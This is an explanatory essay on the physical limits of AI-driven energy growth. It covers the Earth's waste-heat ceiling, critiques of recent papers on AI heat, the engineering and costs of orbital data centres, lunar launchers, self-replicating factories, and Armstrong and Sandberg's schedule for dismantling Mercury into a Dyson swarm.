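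The amount of sunlight that must be reflected also doubles each time energy use doubles. Offsetting 1,000 TW requires reflecting less than 1% of incoming sunlight, but offsetting 32,000 TW, five doublings later, would require reflecting about 18%. By then, the reflectors would be competing with solar panels and crops for light.

Removing greenhouse gases would also allow the Earth to take more waste heat. The 2.7 watts per square metre that these gases trap equals about 1,400 TW of heat. The air holds about a trillion tonnes of excess carbon dioxide, and at 10 gigajoules per tonne, capturing it would take the output of a 1,000 TW economy for about four months (the oceans would then release more). An industrial explosion could therefore probably undo most of the greenhouse warming that came before it, but this gain would come only once and would allow little more than one doubling of an economy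 that size.

### Recent claims about AI and the planet's heat

*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026), by Robert Nachtrieb of the MIT Sloan School and Steven Smith of the rocket company Blue Origin, defines a "Kelvin limit" at which waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to 373 kelvin, the boiling point of water. The paper finds that energy use would have to rise about 22,000-fold to reach this limit. At a continuous growth rate r, this would take k/r years, where k is the natural logarithm of the required rise, or about 10. At 15% a year, the recent growth rate of data-centre electricity use, it would take 67 years.

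The k of 10 needs a small correction because it comes from starting the Earth at 255 kelvin (−18°C), the temperature it would have without a greenhouse effect. With the actual temperature of 288 kelvin, Balbi and Lingam's equation gives a k of 9.3 and a time of 62 years. The limit is then about 220,000 TW, more than all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so only fuel or power from space could bring the planet to that limit.

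A much larger problem is that Nachtrieb and Smith apply the growth rate of data centres to all of the world's energy use. They report that AI used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, or about 0.05 TW. If AI's use alone grew by 15% a year, it would take just over 100 years to boil the oceans. They also expect AI to use as much electricity as everything else combined by about 2050, although their growth rates put this in the late 2050s. Their simulation leaves out the Kelvin limit, so energy use keeps growing until the seas run out of deuterium in 2200, long after the planet would have become too hot for anyone to use the energy.

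The blog post *The Kelvin Limit* (2026) correctly points out that 67 years is an upper bound, because people would die long before the surface reached boiling point. Growth of 15% a year from today's total energy use would reach the 6°C threshold in about 42 years. But the post treats the starting figure as demand from data centres alone, and so misses the paper's main weakness.

*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (William and Lei Zhu, 2026) gives a much shorter deadline, a "6.5-year countdown" to irreversible ecological collapse. It proposes AI's heat as a new planetary boundary, a limit that civilisation must not cross. The calculation starts from the Earth's energy imbalance, the difference between the energy it absorbs and the energy it radiates. At 1.36 watts per square metre, the imbalance adds 2.19 × 10²² joules of heat a year. The paper estimates that warming the Earth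 by 1°C takes 4.76 × 10²³ joules and that 0.3°C remains before warming reaches 1.5°C. That remaining warming would take 1.42 × 10²³ joules, or 6.5 years at the current rate.

This sum does not include AI. The imbalance comes almost entirely from greenhouse gases, and the paper calls the heat from AI "currently a minor factor". If all the world's data centres use 0.05 TW, their heat is about 0.0001 watts per square metre, or about 1/13,000 of the imbalance. Switching them all off would extend the countdown by about four hours, not counting the carbon dioxide from the power stations that supply them.

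In one of their scenarios, uncontrolled growth in computing shortens the countdown to four or five years. AI would have to release an average of 200 to 430 TW of heat over that period, at least ten times humanity's current total energy use. Zhu and Zhu undermine this scenario in their next paper, *The Structural Case for the Eco-Civilization Paradigm* (2026), where they put all human waste heat at one thirty-sixth of the imbalance and conclude that eliminating it would barely change the timeline.

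The countdown is doubtful even as a forecast of greenhouse warming. It implies warming of 0.46°C a decade, well above the pace of recent decades. Climate scientists also do not generally expect the whole global ecosystem to collapse at 1.5°C of warming, although damage is likely to increase as warming passes that level.

### How soon growth would reach the limits

The table shows how long energy use would take to grow from 19 TW to each level if it doubled every year or every two weeks. One year is roughly the doubling time Binder calculates for an automated economy with current production methods, and two weeks is within the range for his fast-copying solar design. For fuel, the power is the total heat released.

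| Level of energy use | Power (TW) | Doubling every year | Doubling every two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel: 1.2–2.0°C of warming, with feedbacks | 1,000 | 5.7 years | 11 weeks |
| Solar panels on all deserts | 2,000 | 6.7 years | 13 weeks |
| Solar panels on all land | 6,000 | 8.3 years | 17 weeks |
| Fuel: 6°C of warming, without feedbacks | 10,400 | 9.1 years | 18 weeks |
| Solar panels on all land and sea | 19,000 | 10 years | 20 weeks |
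| Fuel: loss of the oceans, without feedbacks | 88,000 | 12.2 years | 24 weeks |

With feedbacks, only about 4,000 TW would warm the Earth by 6°C, and energy use is less than eight doublings from that level. An economy that ran on fuel would reach a dangerous level of heat before a solar economy ran out of land. Even a twofold error in the climate estimates would shift these dates by only one doubling.

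*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments about growth, concludes that fundamental physical limits are "very unlikely" to prevent AI from causing explosive growth this century. Its examples include the speed of light and the Landauer limit, which are both remote. The Earth's heat limit is much closer, but it is consistent with the review's conclusion because it could end an industrial explosion on Earth only after one was well under way. An economy that reached 1,000 TW in six years would already have increased its energy use about fiftyfold.

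Solar power would stop growing as soon as panels covered all the available land, but waste heat would take much longer to have an effect because the oceans have to warm first. An economy that doubled every two weeks would have released about 1.7 × 10²¹ joules by the time it reached 1,000 TW. That would warm the planet by less than 0.01°C, based on Zhu and Zhu's figure for the Earth's heat capacity. If the economy then stayed at 1,000 TW, the Earth would at first warm by about 0.07°C a year, or somewhat faster while only the upper ocean was absorbing the heat. At 6,000 TW it would warm by about 0.4°C a year.

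A fast-growing economy could therefore pass a safe level of energy use within weeks, with little effect for years. Nothing physical would force its owners to stop there, so they would have to agree on a limit in advance, or use the delay to cut back, reflect more sunlight or move production elsewhere. 80,000 Hours calls waste heat the hardest of the Earth's limits to engineer around, and expects it to push industry into space, starting with computer chips because there is little reason to keep them on Earth.

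## Collecting energy and running computers in orbit

Satellites can collect sunlight without covering any land, and they radiate their waste heat to space instead of warming the Earth. A satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit flies along the boundary between day and night and almost never enters the Earth's shadow. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from Google, estimates that a solar panel there receives up to eight times as much energy a year as one on the ground at middle latitudes. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) estimates three to five times as much as at a good site on the ground. The ratio depends on how sunny the ground site is and whether its panels turn to follow the Sun.

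The main difficulty with solar power from space has always been getting the electricity to the ground. Computers in orbit avoid this problem because they use the electricity there and can send their product, data, by laser or radio. A steelworks in orbit, by contrast, would need ore launched to it and steel brought back.

### Proposals and test flights

Only small test satellites have flown so far. The American start-up Starcloud launched a refrigerator-sized satellite with an Nvidia graphics processor in November 2025, according to *Eyes turn to space to feed power-hungry data centers* (Urbain, 2025). Forethought gives its weight as 60 kilograms. Forethought also reports that a Chinese network with 12 working satellites has run Alibaba's Qwen3 model in orbit. Google launched a test satellite in October 2026 with four of its own AI chips and 1,000 watts of solar power, according to *FCC approves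 Elon Musk’s 1-million-satellite 'Starmind' orbital data center plan* (Tom's Hardware).

Google's Project Suncatcher aims to link many satellites into one large computer. Training a big AI model requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that each link between satellites would have to carry about 10 terabits a second. Commercial laser links carry at most 0.1 terabits a second. A laser beam spreads out as it travels, so halving the distance quadruples the power that reaches the receiver. The proposed cluster therefore has 81 satellites within a radius of one kilometre, with neighbours only 100 to 200 metres apart. A laboratory test of one link reached 0.8 terabits a second in each direction.

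SpaceX has much larger plans. On 30 January 2026 it asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to operate up to one million satellites. It also asked to be exempt from the usual deployment deadlines, according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). The FCC approved the network, called Starmind, on 25 November but set deadlines. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026) lists them as one working satellite by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and all one million by 2040.

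SpaceX launched about 2,500 satellites for its Starlink internet network in 2025. At that rate, launching a million satellites would take 400 years, which explains why Amazon, a competitor, told the FCC the job could take centuries. SpaceX plans the first launch for late 2027, according to The Straits Times' *US clears SpaceX to launch up to one million orbital data centre*. Blue Origin has applied to operate another 51,600 satellites, according to SoftwareSeni's *SpaceX and the Million-Satellite FCC Filing* (2026).

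### The energy flow through one satellite

SpaceX calls its first design AI1. In a 29 May letter to the FCC, SpaceX (2026) describes a 3,000-kilogram satellite with an area of 800 square metres, including 100 for the body and radiators. If the other 700 square metres are solar array, they intercept 953 kilowatts of sunlight. Cells that are 22% efficient would turn this into 210 kilowatts of electricity, the same output that The Free Press Journal's *How Will SpaceX's AI Data Centres Work In Space?* gives for AI1.

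The array reflects the remaining 740 kilowatts or radiates them as heat from its front and back. The computers use 175 kilowatts on average and up to 250 at peak, so batteries presumably supply the peaks. Tom's Hardware gives a computing load of 120 kilowatts. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, which a liquid carries to separate radiators.

Much of the fleet would not have constant sunlight. Under the plan in SpaceX's letter, about 600,000 of the million satellites would be in orbits tilted roughly 30 degrees from the equator, which cross the Earth's shadow on every circuit. In the lowest of these orbits, a satellite spends up to 37% of its time in the dark. It would need larger batteries than a satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit or have to do less computing.

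### How large the radiators must be

With no air to carry heat away, a satellite can only radiate it. A flat panel that radiates from both sides emits

P = 2εσT⁴ watts per square metre,

where T is its absolute temperature, σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸, and ε, the emissivity, is 1 for a perfect radiator. At 300 kelvin (27°C), a perfect panel emits about 920 watts per square metre. Real panels emit slightly less and also absorb some heat from the Sun and the Earth. Forethought's figures, for white panels with an emissivity of 0.92, give the following areas.

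| Panel temperature | Net heat shed (W per square metre) | Area for 175 kW (square metres) | Area for 1 TW (square kilometres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20°C | 633 | 276 | 1,580 |
| 40°C | 866 | 202 | 1,150 |
| 80°C | 1,485 | 118 | 670 |

The solar array for 1 TW would cover about 3,300 square kilometres, so the radiators need less area than the solar panels. White paint absorbs about 9% of sunlight, but Forethought's formula wrongly applies that figure to the Earth's infrared radiation too. The paint absorbs more of the infrared, because a surface that emits infrared well also absorbs it well. Correcting this small error lowers the estimated heat shed by about 50 watts per square metre. Turning the radiators edge-on to the Sun, as SpaceX intends, would more than offset that loss.

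The Free Press Journal reports that AI1's radiators have an area of 160 square metres, while New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* gives 110. If both figures count each two-sided panel once, the panels would have to average about 47°C to shed 175 kilowatts with the larger area, and 78°C with the smaller. Forethought puts the practical limit for the cooling liquid at 40°C to 60°C, because chips slow down at around 85°C and must be hotter than the liquid that cools them. The larger radiators would therefore work at average load, but the smaller ones would probably be too hot.

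Weight is a bigger problem than area. The International Space Station's radiators shed about 13 watts of heat per kilogram, so AI1 would need 13.5 tonnes of them, over four times the planned mass of the whole satellite. Forethought estimates that carbon-fibre panels running at higher temperatures could shed 175 to 360 watts per kilogram, which would cut the radiators' mass to between half a tonne and a tonne. Nobody has flown such panels at this scale, and NASA's ground tests of similar ones suggest about 90 watts per kilogram.

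According to The Free Press Journal, the astrophysicist Adam Becker has said that a vacuum traps heat like a thermos flask. The comparison is misleading, because a thermos has shiny walls that emit very little heat, while engineers coat radiators to emit as much as possible. AI1 is physically possible, but only with much lighter radiators than anyone has used in orbit.

*Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes another option, which is to spread the chips across the back of the solar array. Each panel would then radiate all the solar energy it absorbed as heat. If a panel absorbed 90% of the sunlight hitting it and had an emissivity of 0.85 on both sides, it would settle at about 63°C. That is slightly too hot for today's chips, but the design would save the weight of separate radiators and most of the pipes.

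### Radiation, repairs and collisions

Fast protons and other particles damage chips gradually and can change stored data. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues put Google's Trillium AI chip in a proton beam to measure both effects. A chip behind 10 millimetres of aluminium in their chosen orbit would receive about 150 rad a year, or 750 rad in a five-year mission (the rad is a unit of absorbed radiation). The chip's memory first showed faults at 2,000 rad, and one chip was still working at 15,000 rad.

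Errors that nobody notices are more troublesome. The chip made about one such error for every 17 rad of radiation, or about nine a year in orbit. For a chip that answers one query a second, that is one error in over three million answers. But a training run on 10,000 such chips would have an undetected error about every six minutes, and a wrong result from one chip can spread to the others.

The dose also rises steeply with altitude. Forethought gives 1,000 to 2,000 rad a year at 800 kilometres and expects chips between 800 and 1,000 kilometres to start degrading within a year or two, even with shielding. SpaceX plans to put half its satellites between 946 and 1,002 kilometres.

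Technicians replace failed chips on the ground, but Forethought assumes that nobody repairs satellites. It uses a failure rate of 9% a year, based on one of Meta's clusters. After five years, 38% of the original chips would have failed, and the average loss over the period would be about 20%. Some of the solar panel and radiator capacity would then go unused, although a designer could plan for this by using cheap solar cells that lose power at a similar rate.

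Dead satellites can also hit others. SpaceX calculates that a satellite that failed below 600 kilometres would fall back within two years, and that its chance of hitting a large object before then would be between 1 in 3,800 and 1 in 1,400. About 200,000 of its satellites would fly at those heights. If 1% of them failed and could not be controlled, the expected number of collisions would be just under one. These odds exclude impacts on the solar arrays, which make up most of the satellite's area, because SpaceX's tests suggest that such impacts create little debris.

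A dead satellite can stay in orbit for centuries at higher altitudes, where the air is thinner. The FCC has accepted SpaceX's debris plan only for satellites below 600 kilometres, which would carry about 35 gigawatts of computing. The other 800,000 satellites need further approval.

### Energy payback of a launch

SpaceX's reusable rocket, Starship, is still in testing. According to Forethought, it carries 4,500 tonnes of propellant and a payload of 150 tonnes. If the engines burn 3.6 kilograms of oxygen with each kilogram of methane, about 980 tonnes of the propellant is methane, which contains 49 terajoules of energy at 50 megajoules per kilogram. Making the liquid oxygen takes perhaps another 3.5 terajoules. The total is 350 megajoules per kilogram of payload, about ten times the 34 megajoules that a kilogram gains by reaching orbit. SpaceX's current rocket, Falcon 9, burns about 155 tonnes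 of kerosene to launch some 17 tonnes of satellites, which takes roughly 390 megajoules per kilogram of payload.

Making the rocket adds little to the energy used per kilogram of payload if the rocket flies often. If its two stages weigh 400 tonnes empty, took 100 megajoules per kilogram to make and fly 25 times, making them adds about 10 megajoules per kilogram of payload.

The satellite's embodied energy is the least certain figure. The earlier solar-farm example used 10 gigajoules per kilowatt. At that rate, making the cells for AI1's array would take about 1.5 terajoules, or 500 megajoules per kilogram of satellite. This estimate includes glass and frames that a satellite doesn't need, which leaves some allowance for the radiators and computers.

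The energy payback time is the total energy per kilogram divided by the satellite's power per kilogram. AI1 has 175 kilowatts of computing and a mass of 3,000 kilograms, which is 58 watts per kilogram. Dividing 860 million joules per kilogram by 58 watts per kilogram gives a payback time of about 171 days. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Energy (MJ per kg) | Payback (days) |
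|---|---|---|
| None | 860 | 171 |
| Starship carries 200 tonnes instead of 150 | 770 | 153 |
| Starship flies once and carries 200 tonnes | 960 | 191 |
| Solar-powered plants make the methane at 50% efficiency | 1,190 | 235 |
| Making the satellite takes twice as much energy | 1,360 | 270 |
| The satellite supplies 100 watts per kilogram | 860 | 100 |
| The satellite supplies 24 watts per kilogram | 860 | 415 |

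Power per kilogram matters most. SpaceX's target is 100 watts per kilogram, while Forethought's launch scenarios imply about 24. Older satellites supply much less. One of OneWeb's communication satellites supplies about 5 watts per kilogram, based on the masses and power levels that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues list. At that level, the payback time would be about five years. Reusing the rocket makes a launch much cheaper but saves little energy, because most of the energy is in the propellant.

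Even the energy needed for launch would matter little if satellites were light enough. A square metre of Binder's plastic-film panel weighs 100 grams and takes 4 megajoules to make. Launching it would take another 36 megajoules, but it would generate about 340 watts in orbit, compared with 40 on the ground. It would therefore recover the energy used to make and launch it in about 33 hours, while a panel on the ground would recover its manufacturing energy in 28. These figures cover only the panel, which Binder did not design to survive in space.

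Even with a short payback time, the number of satellites can grow only as fast as industry on Earth can build and launch them. A satellite's electricity stays in orbit, so the energy for the next launch has to come from the ground.

### Launching a terawatt a year

SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) predicts that rockets like Starship will put millions of tonnes into orbit each year. According to Space Connect, SpaceX's application describes a scenario of hourly flights carrying 200 tonnes each, which would lift about 1.75 million tonnes a year. At 100 kilowatts of computing per tonne, one million tonnes would provide 100 gigawatts, and SpaceX sees a way to launch 1 terawatt a year from Earth.

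| Power per tonne of satellite | Tonnes needed for 1 TW | Starship flights at 200 tonnes | Flights per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kW (SpaceX's target) | 10 million | 50,000 | 137 |
| 58 kW (AI1) | 17 million | 86,000 | 235 |
| 24 kW (implied by Forethought) | 42 million | 208,000 | 570 |

Even at SpaceX's target, putting 1 TW of capacity in orbit each year would take about 50,000 launches, or nearly six an hour. Current US approvals allow 145 Starship launches a year, which Forethought estimates would carry about 0.5 GW. Energy would not be the obstacle, because propellant for 50,000 launches would contain about 2.6 exajoules, less than half a percent of the world's annual energy supply. Rockets would be harder to supply. If each flew 25 times, SpaceX would need 2,000 new ones a year, but its long-term goal is to build about 365.

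If the number of flights doubled every year, it would grow from 145 to 50,000 in a little over eight years. But satellites wear out, and if each lasted five years, launching 1 TW of capacity a year could never sustain more than 5 TW in orbit. On the ground, an economy that doubled yearly would add 19 TW in its first year. Rockets from Earth could therefore move a large part of the AI industry into orbit but would support only a small part of the growth in an industrial explosion.

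Chip production would limit the pace too. Elon Musk said that putting 100 gigawatts of AI satellites into orbit each year would first require making 100 gigawatts of AI computers on Earth (SatNews, 2026). By comparison, all the world's data centres used an average of about 55 gigawatts in 2025, according to Live Trading News' *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts*.

### What computing in orbit would cost

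Forethought concludes that, assuming AI doesn't transform the economy in the meantime, orbital data centres probably won't provide a meaningful share of computing before 2030 but could account for much or even most of the new capacity built in the 2030s. This conclusion depends mainly on launch cost, which Forethought puts at about $1,500 per kilogram today. A Starship flown ten times would bring this down to $93, and one flown 25 times to $51. Propellant and ground operations set a floor of about $13.

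The table gives Forethought's estimates for one gigawatt of computing over five years.

| Location and power source | Cost ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Earth, from the grid | 37.6 |
| Earth, off-grid solar and gas | 36.8 |
| Earth, off-grid with no gas | 42.5 |
| Orbit, launch at $250 per kilogram | 48.2 |
| Orbit, launch at $100 per kilogram | 35.0 |
| Orbit, launch at $50 per kilogram | 30.3 |

Computing hardware accounts for $25.6 billion in every row, so cheaper power can save only part of the rest. At $100 per kilogram, orbit is 5% to 7% cheaper than the grid or solar and gas. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy, *Will we really put data centers in space*, doubted that $4 billion would buy all the satellites' engines, navigation equipment, laser links and batteries and also pay for assembly and testing. If those items cost 50% more, most or all of the saving would disappear.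 The commenter also thought it generous to assume that chips fail no faster in space.

Forethought's lower hurdle is a launch cost of $250 per kilogram, at which solar power from orbit would match the cost of off-grid solar and gas on the ground. This figure favors orbit because it charges the whole cost of the ground equipment to five years of use, although solar panels and turbines last much longer. If that equipment lasts 20 years and its owner replaces the batteries once, the launch cost has to fall to about $40 per kilogram, or about $135 with much lighter solar arrays, leaving out interest. The six totals in the table do spread the cost of ground equipment over 20 years.

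Agüera y Arcas and colleagues expect launch prices to fall to $200 per kilogram by about 2035 if SpaceX flies Starship about 180 times a year and the price keeps falling by 20% each time the total mass launched doubles. At that price, launching a satellite like today's Starlinks would cost about $810 per kilowatt for each year of its life, which is within the $570 to $3,000 per kilowatt per year that American data centres pay for electricity. This comparison understates the cost of power in orbit, because the $810 leaves out the satellite itself, while the price of electricity covers the power station.

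Consultants are more sceptical. BCG estimates that orbital data centres now cost 2.5 to 3 times as much as those on Earth and thinks they are unlikely to become competitive. Thunder Said Energy estimates that they cost about twice as much. SpaceX itself has warned investors that the technology is unproven and may never be commercially viable, according to Via Satellite (2026).

Full automation would probably make rockets and satellites cheaper, but it would do the same for solar farms and batteries. As long as there is spare desert, a fast-growing economy would have little reason to put its power supply in orbit. Orbit makes much more sense once land is scarce or the Earth nears its limit for waste heat, and by then the economy would need thousands of terawatts. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues expect the dawn-dusk band of low orbits to have room only for satellites generating terawatts, so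 most of the satellites would have to go further out.

### Why the Moon enters the argument

At 100 kilowatts per tonne, 1,000 TW of satellites would weigh 10 billion tonnes. Launching that much from the Earth would take 50 million Starship flights. Launching from the Moon would take less energy, because an object needs a speed of only 2.4 kilometres per second to escape, or 2.8 megajoules per kilogram. The Moon has no air, so an electric track could throw cargo into space without a rocket, as the physicist Gerard O'Neill proposed in the 1970s. At 50% efficiency, the track would use about 6 megajoules per kilogram of cargo, roughly a sixtieth of the energy in the propellant Starship needs per kilogram.

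A launcher that sent up 10 million tonnes a year, enough for 1 terawatt of satellites, would need only about 1.8 gigawatts on average. If it accelerated them at 100 times the Earth's gravity, its track would be about 3 kilometres long. The satellites would have to survive that acceleration, or robots could assemble them in space from simpler parts.

Lunar soil is rich in silicon, aluminium, iron and oxygen, which could supply solar cells, frames and radiators. It contains very little carbon or hydrogen, so a plastic film like Binder's would be a poor choice. Chips could still come from the Earth because they weigh little. If they and other complicated parts made up 10% of a satellite's mass, adding 1 TW a year would take 5,000 Starship flights from the Earth instead of 50,000. Signals from satellites as far away as the Moon would take 1.3 seconds each way, which would matter in conversation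 but hardly at all for long calculations.

The first lunar factory would be expensive to deliver because a Starship bound for the Moon would have to refuel in Earth orbit, which might take ten or more extra flights. In that case, landing a tonne of machinery on the Moon would use as much launch capacity as putting ten tonnes of satellites into Earth orbit, so the factory would save launches only after making more than ten times its own weight in satellite parts.

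## Taking planets apart to build solar collectors

A lunar factory that could copy itself would need only one delivery from Earth. Its copies could make further copies from local rock and sunlight, so the number of rockets would no longer limit growth. The largest project worked out on this principle is to mine a whole planet and turn it into a Dyson swarm, which is very many separate solar collectors that orbit a star and capture much of its light. A complete swarm would intercept the Sun's whole output, which is 44 doublings above present energy use.

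### Dyson's shell

The idea comes from the physicist Freeman Dyson. In *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* (1960), he suggested that astronomers could find alien civilisations by their waste heat. A civilisation that kept growing would eventually use all of its star's light and give off the energy as infrared radiation.

Dyson used the solar system to show that this was not absurd. An industry that grew by 1% a year would become 10^12 times larger in about 3,000 years. Jupiter, with a mass of about 2 × 10^27 kilograms, could supply the material. He estimated that taking the planet apart and rearranging it would require 10^37 joules, or 800 years of the Sun's output. Spread over a sphere at twice the Earth's distance from the Sun, Jupiter would form a shell two or three metres thick, which he thought could be made habitable. The shell's outer surface would radiate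 heat at roughly 5°C.

Many readers took Dyson's shell "revolving around the sun" to be a solid ball, which would be impossible to build with known materials. The Sun's gravity would put a rigid shell as dense as water under about 200 gigapascals of pressure, over 100 times what strong steel can bear. Separate collectors avoid this because each follows its own orbit. Dyson did not claim that people would build such a structure, and he described no machines that could do it.

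### A factory on the Moon

A NASA summer study in 1980 tried to design the machines. Its report, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), describes a 100-tonne "seed" factory that would land on the Moon and unfold into a disc 120 metres across. Paving robots would melt lunar soil into a floor of basalt slabs, and mining robots would dig more soil from a pit around the edge. A chemical plant would use acid to separate the soil into elements, and other machines would cast, cut and assemble the parts. A roof of solar cells would supply 1.7 megawatts.

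The seed would make 100 tonnes of its own components in one working year. That takes about 540 megajoules per kilogram, about 25 times the energy needed to make steel. The study's growth table counts each working year as two calendar years, presumably because the Moon's surface is dark half the time. If each factory built a copy of itself, the number of factories would double every two years, reaching 512 after 20 years.

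Growth would be faster if all the factories worked together on each new one. The second would then take half a working year, the third a third of one, and so on, so the time needed to reach N factories would be

T = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N working years.

This sum grows like the logarithm of N, so the number of factories doubles about every 17 months. After 20 calendar years there would be 12,367. This is the best possible case because it assumes that any number of factories can share one job without interfering with each other. Freitas (1981) called the design's numbers "only crude estimates".

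The hardest requirement is closure, meaning that the factory can make everything it is made of. Earlier studies of space manufacturing had reached 90% to 96% by mass and left the rest, such as microchips and ball bearings, to come from the Earth. Freitas and Gilbreath called these imports "vitamin parts". To see what full closure would cost, they calculated how many kilograms of lunar soil a factory would have to process for each kilogram it made:

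| Materials the factory uses | Number of elements | Soil needed for full closure (kg per kg) |
|---|---|---|
| The lunar factory's own design | 18 | 45 |
| A typical mix of minerals used in the United States | 28 | 1,631 |
| A fuller list of American industrial materials | 84 | 2,984 |

All three reach 90% closure with only 2 to 14 kilograms of soil. The last few percent are harder to supply because they consist of rare elements, so the team designed the factory to do without most of them. The design still includes a chip plant, which *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) lists at 7 tonnes and about 20 kilowatts. The plant is one of the least believable parts of the design, because chip factories on Earth are expensive and complex.

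The Space Studies Institute's *1980 Solar Power Satellite Program Review* (1980) describes a lighter and faster rival proposal from the same year, a 37-tonne lunar installation whose machine shop would build another launcher, processing plant and machine shop in 90 days.

### Robots in the desert

In 1995 the physicists Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt published a design for self-replicating robots on Earth, partly inspired by Dyson's later idea of rock-eating machines in the desert. The robots, called auxons, would be 10 to 30 centimetres long and run on a grid of electrified ceramic tracks. Some would scrape up an inch of dirt, others would carry it to ovens, and the rest would turn the metals and silicon from the ovens into solar panels, tracks and more robots.

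The ovens would separate the dirt in a ten-step cycle at up to 2,300°C. Bass explains the chemistry in *Robot, Build Thyself*, an article from the same year. Silicon takes oxygen from iron, magnesium and other metals and becomes quartz. Carbon then takes the oxygen from the quartz, which gives back the silicon and leaves carbon monoxide. Hydrogen turns the carbon monoxide into carbon and water, and electricity splits the water to recover the hydrogen. In principle, the cycle uses up only dirt and energy. Freitas and Merkle point out that hot hydrogen leaks easily and could explode in air, and that Lackner and Wendt never listed what the robots would be made of. The design therefore shows how the chemicals could be recycled, but not that the system could produce every material its machines need.

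Freitas and Merkle give a doubling time of three to six months. Bass gives six months and adds that a colony the size of a football field could cover the continent in ten years, but Bass's two figures are inconsistent. Ten years at six months per doubling allows twenty doublings, which would turn a football field into about 5,600 square kilometres, roughly the size of Delaware. Covering North America would take 32 doublings, so the colony would have to double about every four months to do it in ten years, which is within Freitas and Merkle's range.

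### The energy needed to take a planet apart

Gravitational binding energy is the energy needed to pull all of a body's material apart against its own gravity. For a ball of uniform density it is

U = 3GM²/5R,

where M is the mass, R the radius and G the gravitational constant. Mercury has a mass of 3.3 × 10^23 kilograms and a radius of 2,440 kilometres, which gives 1.8 × 10^30 joules. The next table compares this with other bodies. The last column shows how much material each would provide if spread over a sphere around the Sun at Mercury's distance.

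| Body | Binding energy (joules) | Time for the Sun to radiate it | Mass per square metre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceres, the largest asteroid | 7.5 × 10^25 | 0.2 seconds | 22 grams |
| The Moon | 1.2 × 10^29 | 5 minutes | 1.7 kg |
| Mercury | 1.8 × 10^30 | 78 minutes | 7.8 kg |
| The Earth | 2.2 × 10^32 | about a week | 142 kg |
| Jupiter | 2.1 × 10^36 | 170 years | 45,000 kg |

The figure for Jupiter is about a fifth of Dyson's, which also included rearranging the material. The formula gives somewhat low values for both the Earth and Jupiter because they are denser towards the centre.

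The Sun emits enough energy in an hour and a quarter to dismantle Mercury, but only a finished swarm of solar collectors could capture all of it. A builder starting with one square kilometre of solar panels would have about 3 gigawatts. If a tenth of that went into lifting material, dismantling Mercury would take 190 trillion years.

### The Mercury schedule

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculated how quickly growth could close that gap. They were mainly interested in colonising other galaxies. They found that six hours of the Sun's output would be enough to launch probes towards every galaxy still within their reach, and they needed to show that a civilisation could collect that much power.

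They chose Mercury because it could supply the material close to where the collectors would orbit. Sunlight there is almost seven times as strong as at Earth. Mercury is also about 70% metal, mostly iron, which suits large reflectors. Its gravity is weak, so accelerating a kilogram from the surface to escape speed takes 9 megajoules, compared with 63 from Earth, and there is no air to slow cargo launched from an electric track.

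Their schedule rests on five assumptions:

- The builders start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
- A third of the sunlight that strikes a collector reaches Mercury as usable power.
- A tenth of that power lifts material into space, and the rest goes into refining or is lost.
- Half of the material is suitable for collectors.
- Each batch takes five years to turn into collectors and place in orbit.

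Half of Mercury's mass, spread over the whole sphere, would give 3.9 kilograms per square metre, the same as a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. Armstrong and Sandberg consider this ample because they expect most of a collector to be film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a light frame, which would focus sunlight onto a heat engine or solar cells.

In the first five years, the starting panels lift about 5 million tonnes of rock. Half of it becomes about 680 square kilometres of collectors, the first of which start working in year five. Power then rises from 3 gigawatts to about 2 terawatts by year ten. The new collectors power far more mining, and the material mined becomes more working collectors five years later. Armstrong and Sandberg's simulation finishes taking Mercury apart after 31 years and 85 days, with most of the planet removed in the last four years.

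### Which assumption controls the result

Each square metre of collector requires 7.8 kilograms of rock. Lifting and processing that much rock takes about 710 megajoules, and the collector delivers 3,000 watts, so it recovers that energy in under three days. If collectors could start work at once, they would double in number every two days or so, and Mercury would be gone in about 100 days. The five-year delay therefore accounts for nearly all of the three decades.

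Binder's formula for construction delays gives the same answer. With a payback time of 2.7 days and a delay of five years, the number of collectors doubles about every eight and a half months. The table uses a simplified cycle in which the energy needed to lift each kilogram stays constant during growth. This simplification gives 35 years instead of 31, but the table still shows how much each assumption matters.

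| Change | Years to dismantle Mercury |
|---|---|
| None | 35 |
| Start with 1,000 square kilometres of panels | 28 |
| Lifting and processing take a tenth of the energy | 24 |
| Lifting and processing take ten times the energy | 58 |
| Delay of one year | 10 |
| Delay of ten years | 62 |

Armstrong and Sandberg do not derive the five years from any design, noting only that it is much longer than the 88 days Mercury takes to orbit the Sun. This suggests that moving a collector into place would not be the slow part. Five years looks cautious compared with the earlier designs. NASA's factory would copy itself in two calendar years, and Lackner and Wendt's robots in a few months. But nobody has built either, so they are weak evidence that the delay could be shorter.

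Armstrong and Sandberg's calculation also counts the energy needed to process material but leaves out the mines, refineries and launchers that do the work. These would have to multiply about 140-fold every five years. If growth instead depends on how fast factories can copy themselves, starting from one 100-tonne seed, making half of Mercury's mass into collectors would take about 60 doublings. That would take 120 years at NASA's slower rate, or 15 to 30 years at three to six months per doubling. These times support Armstrong and Sandberg's remark that the details matter little once the cycle works, since even the longest is little more than a century.

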